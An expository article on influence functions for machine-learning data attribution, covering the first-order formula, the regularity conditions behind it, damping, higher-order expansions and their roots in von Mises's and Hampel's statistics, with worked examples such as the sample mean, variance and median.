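# Higher-order terms in influence expansions and the regularity conditions behind first-order influence functions

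## What an influence function is and what "order" refers to

An influence function measures how much an estimate, or a quantity computed from it, changes when one data point counts slightly more or less. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s to study how a few odd observations can distort an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning, where the estimate is a trained model and the data points are its training examples.

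In practice, an influence function is used to estimate how a model would change if one training example were deleted and the model were trained again. Retraining answers this directly but takes one training run per example, while the influence function uses only the original model. In one of Koh and Liang's demonstrations, a classifier predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They had removed 20 of the 24 young children from its 20,000 training records, so that three of the remaining four were readmissions, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. The learned coefficients gave little hint of the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking children. Ranking the training records by their influence on one of these errors pointed to the four remaining children, whose records were 30 to 40 times as influential as the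 next record.

The estimate is the first term of an expansion in powers of the change to the data. Such expansions go back to Richard von Mises in 1947. Whether the later terms matter depends on how much data one removes and on the shape of the training loss around the fitted model.

### Notation and the first-order formula

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $\ell_i(\theta)$ the loss on training example $i$, with $n$ examples in all. Each example has a data weight $w_i$: a weight of 1 keeps the example, 0 removes it, and 0.9 counts it at nine tenths. Training minimises

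$$L(\theta, w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

The minimiser is $\hat\theta(w)$, written $\hat\theta$ when every weight is 1. The gradient $g_i = \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$ is the vector of slopes of example $i$'s loss. The Hessian $H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla^2 \ell_i(\hat\theta)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss and measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. If training also penalises large parameters, $L$ includes a penalty term with a fixed weight, and $H$ includes that term's second derivatives.

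At a minimum the slope of the training loss is zero. This holds for any choice of weights, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\nabla \ell_j(\hat\theta(w)) = 0.$$

Now change $w_i$ a little. The left side responds in two ways: example $i$'s gradient counts differently, and the minimiser moves, which alters everyone's gradient. The two responses must cancel, because the total stays at zero. Differentiating with respect to $w_i$ and setting all weights to 1 gives

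$$\frac{1}{n}\,g_i + H\,\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial w_i} = 0.$$

The next step is to solve for the derivative, and here $H$ must be invertible. If it is,

$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial w_i} = -\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1} g_i.$$

This is the influence of example $i$ on the parameters. Removing the example lowers $w_i$ by 1, so the predicted change in the parameters is $+\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_i$. The gradient gives the push that example $i$ exerted on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that push into a distance, which is longer in directions where the loss curves less.

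The derivation also assumes that $\hat\theta(w)$ is a differentiable function. The implicit function theorem guarantees this, again provided that $H$ is invertible. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that there is then a neighbourhood of $\hat\theta$ in which the reweighted loss has exactly one minimiser for all weights close enough to 1. This guarantee is local and does not cover other minima that retraining from scratch might reach. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) uses the same argument to track how the fitted parameters change with the training labels instead of the weights.

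Usually the interest lies in something the model does rather than in its parameters. Call that quantity the target function $f(\theta)$. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, use three: the prediction on a test example, the loss on a test example, and the loss on the removed examples themselves. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f(\hat\theta(w))}{\partial w_i} = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} g_i.$$

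When the target is a test loss, a negative value means the example was helping, since removing it should raise the loss. For a fixed target like this one, the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of the predicted effects of removing each member.

Signs and factors of $n$ differ between papers, but the underlying prediction is the same. Koh and Liang add $\epsilon\,\ell_i$ to the average loss, so removal means $\epsilon = -1/n$ and their derivative has no $1/n$ in front. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) sums the losses instead of averaging them, which makes the Hessian $n$ times larger and absorbs the factor of $1/n$. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) drops the factor and flips the sign, so that helpful examples score positive.

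For the loss $\ell_i(\theta) = \frac12(\theta - x_i)^2$, the minimiser is the sample mean $\bar x$, the Hessian is 1 and $g_i = \bar x - x_i$. The formula therefore predicts that removing $x_i$ shifts the mean by $(\bar x - x_i)/n$, while the true shift is $(\bar x - x_i)/(n-1)$. If there are ten points and the removed point is 9 units above the mean, the predicted drop is 0.9 and the true drop is 1. The difference of 0.1 is the remainder, the part of the true change that the kept terms leave out. The full series recovers the true drop exactly, since $0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 + \cdots = 1$. If half the points are removed instead, and their average is 9 units above the overall mean, the true drop is 9. The first term gives 4.5, and the first two together give 6.75.

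### The regularity conditions

It is easy to read the standard assumptions as saying that only the first term exists. They do not say that. The sample mean satisfies all of them for the removal of one point from a large sample, and infinitely many of its later terms are nonzero. What the assumptions provide is that the later terms exist and are small when the change in the data is small. Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019), in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, state them for a series carried to any order $k$. In plain words:

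- The weighted loss has an isolated minimum for every set of weights on the way from the old data to the new. This gives $\hat\theta(w)$ a definite meaning and supplies the zero gradient from which the derivation starts.
- The losses are smooth enough. Each further term needs one more derivative, and bounding the error after order $k$ takes $k+2$ continuous derivatives of each loss.
- The Hessian is invertible, and its eigenvalues (the curvatures along its principal directions) stay above some fixed positive floor near the minimum. Otherwise a tiny change in the weights could send the parameters a very long way.
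- The higher derivatives of the training loss stay below fixed bounds, so that the curvature measured at the old minimum is still a fair guide at the new one.
- The reweighting alters the average gradient, the Hessian and the higher derivatives by no more than a small amount $\delta$. This makes "a small change in the data" precise, and it also keeps the Hessian invertible along the way.

Under these conditions, Giordano and colleagues prove that the error after order $k$ shrinks like $\delta^{k+1}$. If each example's derivatives are bounded, removing one of $n$ examples gives a $\delta$ of size $1/n$, so the first-order error is of size $1/n^2$ and the second-order error is of size $1/n^3$. The largest part of their first-order bound grows with the inverse cube of the smallest Hessian eigenvalue, so halving that eigenvalue makes this part eight times larger.

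Higher-order terms don't help when a loss is too rough for the first-order formula, because they require more derivatives of the same loss. Koh and Liang encountered such a loss in a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose "hinge" loss consists of two straight pieces joined at a corner. The second derivative is zero on the pieces and undefined at the corner, and the influence estimates greatly overstated the effect of removing training points. When Koh and Liang rounded off the corner before computing the derivatives, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the changes measured on the original loss.

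How restrictive the conditions are depends on the model. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2018) expects its first-order conditions to hold for "many reasonable problems". Koh and Liang assume strict convexity, which rules out a second minimum anywhere. Rubinstein and Hopkins object that earlier error bounds rely on strong convexity, a positive lower bound on curvature, over the whole range of parameters, and that this often fails in practice even for convex problems. Their own guarantee needs the lower bound, and a Hessian that does not change too fast, only in a neighbourhood of the approximate solution. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the Hessians of neural networks are often singular or have negative eigenvalues, and that training rarely runs to convergence. At a degenerate minimum, where the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, the expansion in data weights may not exist, which is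 a different failure from having a large remainder.

### Damping and retraining tests

When the Hessian has no inverse, the usual fix is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. This raises every eigenvalue by $\lambda$, so a large enough $\lambda$ makes them all positive. Damping also changes what the formula estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) shows that damping amounts to adding the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \hat\theta\rVert^2$ to the training loss. The damped formula therefore predicts how the model would respond to a removal if this penalty kept its parameters close to their old values.

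Researchers check predictions with a retraining test, in which they alter the data, train again, and compare the measured change in the target function with the predicted one. Koh and Liang did this for a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. The network had not converged after 500,000 iterations and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they set $\lambda = 0.01$. For the 100 most influential training examples, predicted and measured changes in test loss correlated at 0.86. However, they retrained from the existing parameters rather than from scratch. Kreer and colleagues use the linear datamodeling score, a common variant today. To compute it, researchers retrain on many random subsets of the data and calculate the correlation between predicted and measured losses.

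A poor result in such a test does not show that the neglected terms are large. Bae and colleagues split the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- the difference between retraining from the old parameters and from a random start
- the pull of the damping penalty
- the effect of extra training on a model that had not converged
- the linearization error, which comes from stopping at the first term
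- the numerical error in solving for $H^{-1}g_i$

The first three dominated in their experiments, and for most of the networks the last two were at least ten times smaller. Higher-order terms in the data weights could reduce only the linearization error, which Bae and colleagues measured with damping already applied.

### Three meanings of "higher-order"

Papers use "higher-order" to mean at least three different things, and mixing them up causes much of the confusion about what the later terms can do.

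"Order" can refer to the power of the change in data weights. Giordano and colleagues expand in this change, as does *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020). Basu and colleagues point out that for a single example, the first term scales as $1/n$ and the second as $1/n^2$, so the second hardly matters in a large data set. For a group, the second term scales with the square of the fraction removed. "First-order" and "second-order" have this meaning where no other variable appears.

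The higher-order terms also depend on the variable used for the expansion. The statistician Frank Hampel's classical definition, restated in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (Singh, Lucchi and colleagues, 2022), mixes a proportion $\epsilon$ of the new point into the data and multiplies the weight of everything else by $1-\epsilon$. The sample mean is exactly linear in this $\epsilon$, so the higher-order terms from its expansion in the data weights vanish, even though removing a point still has the same effect on the mean. Basu and colleagues also hold the total weight fixed, which is one reason their second-order term differs slightly from that of Giordano and colleagues.

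A second meaning of "order" concerns the curvature of the target function. Suppose the target is the squared loss on a test value that happens to equal $\bar x$. The slope of the target is zero there, so the first-order formula predicts no effect from any removal. But removing any point that differs from the average moves the fitted value off the test value and raises the loss. Even if the new parameters were predicted perfectly, using only the target's slope would leave this error. Koh and colleagues saw some sign of this in their experiments, where plots of predicted against actual effects curved more for test loss than for test predictions.

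The phrase can also refer to third and higher derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, which enter the series from the second-order term on. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition twice gives a second-order term with two parts, one from how reweighting changes the Hessian and one from the third derivatives of the loss. For the sample mean, the third derivatives are zero, so the entire second-order term comes from the change in the Hessian.

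A method can be high-order in one of these respects and low-order in another. The single Newton step keeps the form of the influence formula but replaces $H$ with $H_w$, the Hessian of the reweighted loss at the old parameters:

$$\hat\theta(w) - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,H_w^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-w_i)\,g_i.$$

Expanding $H_w^{-1}$ produces every power of the change in weights but no third derivatives. Koh and colleagues show that the error of this step involves only third and higher derivatives of the loss, so the step is exact for quadratic losses. In the ten-point example, it gives the correct drop of 1. Koh and Liang reach this expression in their derivation, then discard everything beyond the first power of $\epsilon$. The second-order formula of Basu and colleagues also keeps the second power of the weight change and assumes that the third derivatives are small enough to drop.

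The Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues goes the other way. It replaces the single fitted value of the target with an average over a posterior, a probability distribution over parameters given the data, and takes the derivative of that average with respect to one data weight. For a regular model with a nearly Gaussian posterior, their expansion begins, in the notation above,

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} g_i \;-\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\nabla^2 f\, H^{-1}\, \nabla^2 \ell_i\, H^{-1}\right) - \cdots$$

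The first term is the ordinary influence function. The second contains the curvature of the target and of example $i$'s loss, and later terms contain higher derivatives of both. Kreer and colleagues call the result a higher-order generalization, which is accurate for the target function and for parameter space. But it is still a first derivative with respect to the data weights, so using it to predict the effect of removing half the data is a linear extrapolation.

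## 1947 to the 1980s: von Mises's expansion and the case for stopping at the first term

The expansions described so far start from a fitted model and change the weights of its training examples, but the theory behind them began with the problem of how far an estimate lies from the truth when the data are a random sample. Von Mises (1947), in *On the Asymptotic Distribution of Differentiable Statistical Functions*, treated a statistic as a function of a whole distribution and expanded it in a Taylor series. Much of the work over the next four decades went into justifying why the terms after the first nonzero one could be ignored.

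### A statistic as a function of a distribution

Let $F$ be the distribution that generates the data. The empirical distribution $F_n$ puts mass $1/n$ on each of the $n$ observations $X_1,\dots,X_n$. Many statistics have the form $T(F_n)$ for some fixed rule $T$, and estimate $T(F)$. For the mean, $T(F) = \int x\,dF(x)$, and $T(F_n)$ is the sample mean. For the median, $T(F)$ is the point where the cumulative probability reaches one half. For a fitted model, $T(F)$ is the parameter value at which the average gradient of the loss under $F$ is zero, and $T(F_n)$ is the parameter value obtained by training on the sample.

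The rule $T$ has to be the same for every sample size, which the textbook chapter *Functional Delta Method* calls a strong assumption. The sample variance with divisor $n$ satisfies it, but the more familiar version with divisor $n-1$ does not, because duplicating every observation changes its value while leaving $F_n$ unchanged.

To expand the estimation error $T(F_n) - T(F)$, join the two distributions by a straight line, $F_t = F + t(F_n - F)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. Along this line $T(F_t)$ is an ordinary function of one number, so it has an ordinary Taylor series at $t=0$. Evaluating the series at $t=1$ gives

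$$T(F_n) - T(F) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \psi_1(X_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n \psi_2(X_i,X_j) \;+\;\cdots$$

The function $\psi_1(x)$ is the influence function of $T$ at $F$, the rate at which $T$ changes as a little mass at $x$ is mixed into $F$. The function $\psi_2(x,y)$ is the corresponding second derivative, with one mass at $x$ and another at $y$. Both functions, which statisticians call kernels, are centred, meaning that they average to zero when any one argument is drawn at random from $F$, because mixing $F$ with itself leaves it unchanged.

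The double sum, divided by $n^2$, is a V-statistic, named after von Mises. It averages a kernel over all pairs of observations, including each observation paired with itself. The closely related U-statistic leaves those self-pairs out.

### Why the terms shrink

The first-order term is an average of $n$ independent quantities with mean zero, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt n$. The second-order term sums about $n^2$ contributions from pairs of observations and divides by $n^2$. Because $\psi_2$ is centred, the contributions from different pairs are uncorrelated, so their sum has typical size $\sqrt{n^2} = n$. The self-pairs generally do not average to zero, but there are only $n$ of them, so their sum is also of size $n$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives a term of size $1/n$. The $k$-th term contains $k$ factors of $F_n - F$, each of size $n^{-1/2}$, so its typical size is $n^{-k/2}$.

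With 10,000 observations, the first two terms are of order 1/100 and 1/10,000, up to constants that depend on $T$ and $F$. The terms shrink more slowly than they do for deleting a data point, where each order brings a factor of $1/n$, because a random sample lies about $1/\sqrt n$ away from the distribution it was drawn from.

When the expansion is multiplied by $\sqrt n$, the central limit theorem implies that the first-order term approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\mathbb{E}\,\psi_1(X)^2$, while everything else shrinks to zero. The first term is therefore enough for a large-sample standard error or confidence interval, provided that it isn't zero and the remainder is as small as the size count suggests.

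Pinelis (2017), in *Optimal-order uniform and nonuniform bounds on the rate of convergence to normality*, describes bounds of order $1/\sqrt n$ on the distance between the distribution of a maximum likelihood estimate and the normal one, and calls that order optimal. Quadrupling the data halves such a bound. Stopping at the first term accounts for only part of this distance, because the first-order term is itself an average of finitely many observations and is only approximately normal.

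### The variance: an expansion with exactly two terms

Take a distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and mix in a share $\epsilon$ of a point at distance $d$ from the mean. The new mean is $\mu + \epsilon d$. The average squared distance from the *old* mean is $(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2 + \epsilon d^2$. To get the variance, subtract the square of the shift in the mean:

$$T(F_\epsilon) = (1-\epsilon)\sigma^2 + \epsilon d^2 - \epsilon^2d^2 = \sigma^2 + \epsilon\,(d^2 - \sigma^2) - \epsilon^2 d^2.$$

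This expansion is exact for every $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1. The influence function is $d^2-\sigma^2$, so to first order, a point less than one standard deviation from the mean lowers the variance and a more distant point raises it. The second-order term is $-\epsilon^2d^2$, and there are no higher-order terms.

Suppose $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $d = 3$. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the first-order term is 0.08 and the second-order term is a negligible $-0.0009$. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, they are 4 and $-2.25$, so the first-order prediction for the variance is 5, but the true value is 2.75. At $\epsilon = 1$, all the mass is on one point, so the variance is zero. The first-order prediction is 9, and adding the second-order term gives the correct value, $1 + 8 - 9 = 0$.

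The same two terms appear when a random sample replaces the single added point. With divisor $n$, the sample variance satisfies

$$T(F_n) - \sigma^2 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[(X_i-\mu)^2 - \sigma^2\right] - (\bar X - \mu)^2.$$

For 100 normal observations with variance 1, the first part has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The second part is never positive, and its average of $-0.01$ is the entire bias of the estimate, which the divisor $n-1$ removes. A first-order term with mean zero can't produce bias, so statisticians later used higher-order terms to correct the bias of more complicated estimators.

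### The squared mean: an expansion with no first term

Let $T(F)$ be the square of the mean. Mixing in a share $\epsilon$ of a point at distance $d$ from the mean $\mu$ gives

$$(\mu + \epsilon d)^2 = \mu^2 + 2\epsilon\mu d + \epsilon^2d^2.$$

If $\mu$ is not zero, the influence function is $2\mu d$, and $\sqrt n\,(\bar X^2 - \mu^2)$ has a normal limit with variance $4\mu^2\sigma^2$. If $\mu$ is zero, the influence function is zero for every added point, and only the second-order term, $\bar X^2$, remains. This term still shrinks to zero when multiplied by $\sqrt n$, so the right factor is $n$. Since $\sqrt n\,\bar X$ approaches a normal variable with variance $\sigma^2$, the limit of $n\bar X^2$ is $\sigma^2$ times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom (the square of a standard normal variable). This limit is never negative and is strongly skewed, so a normal approximation would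 be wrong however large the sample.

The same problem occurs when the mean is close to zero. The first- and second-order terms have typical sizes $2|\mu|\sigma/\sqrt n$ and $\sigma^2/n$, which are equal when $|\mu| = \sigma/(2\sqrt n)$. With 100 observations and $\sigma = 1$, the second-order term is typically larger when the true mean is within about 0.05 of zero.

Some standard tests belong to this class by design. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far a sample is from a hypothesised distribution $F_0$ by integrating the squared difference between the two cumulative distributions. A squared distance has zero slope where the distance is zero, so the first-order term vanishes exactly when the hypothesis is true.

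Filippova (1962), in *Mises' Theorem on the Asymptotic Behavior of Functionals of Empirical Distribution Functions*, proved the general rule for a broad class of statistics. If the first nonzero term is the $m$-th, then $n^{m/2}\,(T(F_n) - T(F))$ has the same limiting distribution as that term alone. For $m=2$ the limit is $\frac12\sum_k \lambda_k Z_k^2$, where the $Z_k$ are independent standard normal variables and the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $\psi_2$, viewed as an infinite matrix with one row and one column for each possible observation. The squared mean has $\psi_2(x,y) = 2xy$, whose only nonzero eigenvalue is $2\sigma^2$, so the limit is $\sigma^2Z^2$. The lecture notes *Statistical Functionals and the Delta Method* remark that the factor of one half seems to be missing from the version in Robert Serfling's 1980 textbook.

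Statisticians call a centred kernel like this one "degenerate", in a sense unrelated to a degenerate minimum. In the squared-mean example, the expansion is exact and has two terms, but its first coefficient is zero.

### Controlling the remainder

The size count above is not rigorous. A Taylor series along a line describes a short move in a *fixed* direction, but the direction from $F$ to $F_n$ is random and changes with every new observation. Differentiability along each fixed line therefore does not guarantee a small remainder. *Functional Delta Method* acknowledges this and adopts the small remainder as a working hypothesis before proving anything.

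One remedy is to bound the second derivative of $T(F_t)$, because by Taylor's theorem the remainder after the first term is half that derivative at some unknown $t$ between 0 and 1. For the variance, this derivative is constant in $t$, so the bound is immediate. For an estimator that solves an equation, it can be complicated, and one has to bound it at every distribution between $F$ and $F_n$. Another drawback is that one needs the second derivative to justify ignoring it.

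The alternative is to ask for only one derivative but in a stronger sense. Boos and Serfling (1980) point out in *A Note on Differentials and the CLT and LIL for Statistical Functions* that this avoids the higher-order remainder but requires a norm, a measure of distance between distributions. They used the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution functions. For a random sample, the gap between the empirical and true distribution functions is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so if the remainder is small compared with the gap, it is also small compared with $1/\sqrt n$, and the normal limit follows in a couple of lines. Their theorem covers the main robust estimators of the time, which solve an equation much like the zero-gradient condition.

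Let $h$ be a direction of change and $\mathrm{Rem}(th)$ the error of the linear approximation after a step of size $t$ in that direction. All three standard definitions of differentiability require a linear approximation for which $\mathrm{Rem}(th)/t \to 0$ as $t\to0$, but they differ in how uniformly this must hold across directions.

- **Gateaux** differentiability requires it for each fixed direction separately. The error may vanish much more slowly in some directions than in others.
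- **Hadamard** differentiability lets the direction change as the step shrinks, as long as the directions settle down to a limit. Equivalently, the error must vanish uniformly over every compact set of directions. A set is compact, roughly, if finitely many of its members approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy.
- **Fréchet** differentiability requires the error to vanish uniformly over all directions of bounded size, including directions that never settle down.

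Every Fréchet differentiable statistic is Hadamard differentiable, and every Hadamard differentiable one is Gateaux differentiable. The derivative is the same in each case, so one can calculate it along fixed lines and check the stronger property afterwards.

James Reeds worked out which of these suits statistics in his 1976 Harvard dissertation. As Gill (1987) summarises it in *Non- and Semi-Parametric Maximum Likelihood Estimators and the von Mises Method*, Gateaux differentiability is too weak to prove theorems with, while Fréchet differentiability is so strong that hardly any interesting statistic has it. Hadamard differentiability fits because it requires the error to be uniformly small only on compact sets. This is enough because the rescaled deviation $\sqrt n\,(F_n - F)$ converges in distribution as $n$ grows and, with probability as close to one as desired, stays inside a single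 compact set.

The Mann–Whitney test, which is based on the estimated probability that a draw $X$ from one population is no larger than a draw $Y$ from another, illustrates the difference between Hadamard and Fréchet differentiability. Suppose both populations are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with the first approximated by equal masses at $0, 1/n, \dots, (n-1)/n$ and the second by equal masses at $1/n, \dots, 1$. Each approximation is within $1/n$ of the uniform distribution, yet the first-order formula is off by about $1/(2n)$. The error stays at about half the distance as the distance shrinks, so Fréchet differentiability fails. Rescaled to constant height, these deviations look like a saw blade with ever more teeth. They don't approach a limit, so Hadamard differentiability does not require the formula to work for them, and random samples almost never produce them.

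Gill's summary is a little too harsh. Heesterman and Gill (1992), in *A Central Limit Theorem for M-estimators by the von Mises Method*, mention that B. R. Clarke had argued in 1983 that most popular statistics do have a Fréchet derivative. But Clarke's conditions require each observation's term in the estimating equation to be bounded. This excludes maximum likelihood for the normal distribution, and the median and other sample quantiles aren't Fréchet differentiable either. Gill also objected to Serfling's approach of directly assuming that the remainder is negligible for random samples, because he thought this came close to assuming what one has to prove.

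Reeds's dissertation was hard to obtain and contained errors, and Heesterman and Gill report that many researchers ignored it for that reason. Sixteen years after the dissertation, they published a corrected proof of his stronger theorem. The theorem covers estimators that solve an equation of the form "the average of some function of the data and $\theta$ is zero", which includes models fitted to a point where the gradient is zero. For a trained model, the main conditions are that the expected gradient is zero at only one parameter value, that near this value the expected gradient is a continuous and continuously invertible function of the parameters, and that its derivative at this value is an invertible matrix. This matrix is the Hessian of the expected loss, so even this theory, which does not require a second-order derivative of $T$, requires an invertible Hessian.

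In *Von Mises' Method*, Fernholz (1983) described the field as divergent, with ad hoc techniques for different situations, and set out to unify it. Her approach re-expresses each statistic on a standard space of functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose only discontinuities are jumps. Empirical distributions fit in this space because they are step functions. *Calculus on Function Spaces*, another chapter of the same book, develops the rules of differentiation for that space. The most useful is the chain rule, which lets one prove that a complicated statistic is differentiable by building it from simple pieces. According to Gill, Hadamard differentiability is the weakest kind that obeys the chain rule.

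### Hampel's influence curve

Frank Hampel used the first-order term to study what happens to an estimate when a small part of the data does not come from $F$, whereas von Mises had used it to find the estimate's distribution when all the data do. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) describes the influence curve as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator viewed as functional". The curve is $\psi_1(x)$ plotted against the position $x$ of the added observation.

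He had explained why he wanted such a graph a year earlier in *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973), a deliberately provocative survey. Going by the published estimates he could find, 5 to 10% of wrong values in a data set seemed "to be the rule rather than the exception". Even tiny amounts of contamination could upset a classical ranking of methods. For perfectly normal data, the standard deviation is a better measure of spread than the average absolute deviation. John Tukey had considered mixing in a few observations from a normal distribution three times as wide, and a share of 0.18% is enough to reverse the order. The influence curve shows why. A point's influence on the variance grows with the square of its distance from the mean, so a few distant points have an enormous effect.

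A statistician can read several useful numbers off the graph. Its greatest height is the gross-error sensitivity, the worst effect that a small fraction of bad data can have. Its steepest slope is the local-shift sensitivity, which measures the effect of rounding. Its average squared height is the large-sample variance of the estimate. For estimators that solve an averaged equation, the curve is a multiple of the function in that equation, so a statistician can draw the desired curve first and construct the estimator from it. Peter Huber's estimator of location, for instance, treats moderate observations as the mean does and caps the influence of distant ones. Hampel reports that for normal data it is the most efficient choice under a given limit on gross-error sensitivity.

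A small data set from his survey shows the difference a cap makes. Ten patients tried two sleeping drugs, and the difference in extra sleep was between 0.0 and 2.4 for nine of them and 4.6 for the tenth. Removing the 4.6 lowers the mean from 1.58 to 1.24 but leaves the median at 1.3. The other robust estimates that Hampel tried lay between 1.24 and 1.40.

None of this requires a second derivative. The purpose is to compare estimators and design better ones, so it matters whether influence is bounded and how large it gets. First-order predictions are also fairly accurate at the contamination levels Hampel had in mind. If 10% of the data move far to the right of a standard normal distribution, the linear formula predicts a shift of 0.125 in the median, and the true shift is 0.140.

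For heavy contamination, Hampel used the breakdown point, the fraction of bad data at which an estimate becomes completely unreliable. It is one half for the median and practically zero for the mean. Adding terms to the series would not replace this global measure. The mean, for example, has no higher-order terms in the share of contamination, yet a single extreme value can change it by any amount.

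### Cramér's conditions for maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood has its own version of the argument, older than von Mises's, and it shows plainly which assumption deals with which term. The standard conditions go back to Harald Cramér's textbook of 1946. Take a single parameter $\theta$ with true value $\theta_0$. Let $U(\theta)$ be the average over the sample of the derivative of the log-likelihood, known as the score. The estimate $\hat\theta$ makes it zero. Expanding around the true value gives

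$$0 = U(\theta_0) + U'(\theta_0)\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0) + \tfrac12\,U''(\theta^\ast)\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^2,$$

where $\theta^\ast$ is some unknown point between $\theta_0$ and $\hat\theta$. At the true value the score averages to zero over repeated samples, so $U(\theta_0)$ is of size $1/\sqrt n$. By the law of large numbers $U'(\theta_0)$ approaches $-I$, where $I$ is the Fisher information, the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood. If the last term is negligible, then $\hat\theta-\theta_0 \approx U(\theta_0)/I$, which is an average of influence functions.

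The factor $U''$ in the last term is the average third derivative of the log-likelihood. Cramér's condition is that some function $M(x)$ of the data, with a finite average, bounds this third derivative for every $\theta$ in a neighbourhood of $\theta_0$. The bound must hold across a neighbourhood because $\theta^\ast$ is unknown. It limits the last term to roughly half the average of $M$ times $(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^2$, which is of size $1/n$.

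Keeping the next order shows what has been left out:

$$\hat\theta-\theta_0 \approx \frac{U}{I} + \frac{(U'+I)\,U}{I^2} + \frac{U''\,U^2}{2I^3},$$

with $U$ and its derivatives taken at $\theta_0$. The second-order part has two pieces, just as it does for data weights. The first piece comes from the difference between the sample's curvature and its expected value, and the law of large numbers controls it. The second comes from the third derivative, and Cramér's bound controls that.

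For exponentially distributed waiting times with rate $\theta$, the log-likelihood of one observation is $\log\theta - \theta x$. Its second derivative, $-1/\theta^2$, does not depend on the data, so the whole second-order term comes from the third derivative, $2/\theta^3$. The estimate is $1/\bar X$. If the true rate is 1 and the sample mean is 1.1, the first-order approximation to the estimate is 0.9, the second-order approximation is 0.91, and the exact value is 0.909. The third derivative is unbounded as $\theta$ approaches zero, but it is bounded near 1, and Cramér's argument requires a bound only near the true value.

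The remaining conditions, which justify the earlier steps, are that the range of possible observations does not depend on $\theta$, different parameters give different distributions, and the Fisher information is finite and positive. The conclusion concerns only a solution of the likelihood equation near the true value, not any others further away.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The double exponential distribution has log-likelihood $-|x-\theta|$ plus a constant, which has a corner at $\theta = x$ and so lacks the three derivatives Cramér requires. Its maximum likelihood estimate, the sample median, is still asymptotically normal. Heesterman and Gill compare Cramér's conditions with Reeds's and find that neither set implies the other, because Cramér's are stricter about derivatives and Reeds's are stricter about moments.

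The assumption that the information $I$ is positive is harder to drop, because every term in the expansion divides by $I$. This matters when the classical argument is applied to neural networks, whose Hessians typically have some zero eigenvalues. Singh and colleagues add damping for this reason. They keep only the first-order von Mises term, partly for tractability and partly because it usually dominates, but the usual proof that it dominates assumes that the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues.

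### The median where the density is zero

The median gives a simple example of what goes wrong without curvature. Mix a share $\epsilon$ of a point far to the right into a distribution with median $m$. The old distribution now has total mass $1-\epsilon$, so the new median $m_\epsilon$ satisfies

$$(1-\epsilon)\,F(m_\epsilon) = \tfrac12, \qquad\text{or}\qquad F(m_\epsilon) = \frac{1}{2(1-\epsilon)} \approx \frac12 + \frac{\epsilon}{2}.$$

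The median has to move past an extra probability of about $\epsilon/2$. If the density at the median is $p(m) > 0$, that takes a distance of about $\epsilon/(2p(m))$. The influence function is therefore $+1/(2p(m))$ for any point to the right of the median and $-1/(2p(m))$ for any point to the left. It is bounded, but its size is inversely proportional to the density at the median.

Now let the density be $p(x) = |x|$ between $-1$ and 1, which falls to zero exactly at the median. To the right of zero the cumulative probability is $\frac12 + \frac12x^2$. Putting this into the equation and mixing in a point at 1 gives

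$$m_\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}} \approx \sqrt\epsilon.$$

A contamination of 1% moves the median by 0.1, and a contamination of 0.01% moves it by 0.01. The ratio of the shift to the contamination fraction $\epsilon$ grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so the derivative at zero is infinite and the influence function does not exist. Adding a second-order term does not help, because a series in whole powers of $\epsilon$ cannot reproduce a square root. The shift does have a series in powers of $\sqrt\epsilon$, but that is a different expansion, and it cannot be inferred from the first derivative.

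Sampling error changes in the same way. The sample median lies about $1/\sqrt n$ from the true one in an ordinary problem, but here the distance is about $n^{-1/4}$ and the limiting distribution is not normal. With 10,000 observations, the typical error is around 0.1 rather than 0.01, and halving it takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times.

In terms of training losses, this is a degenerate minimum. The median minimises the expected absolute error $\mathbb{E}\,|X-\theta|$, whose second derivative is $2p(\theta)$. With $p(\theta) = |\theta|$, the loss near the minimum is a constant plus $|\theta|^3/3$. The minimum is still unique, so the estimate is well defined, but the curvature there is zero.

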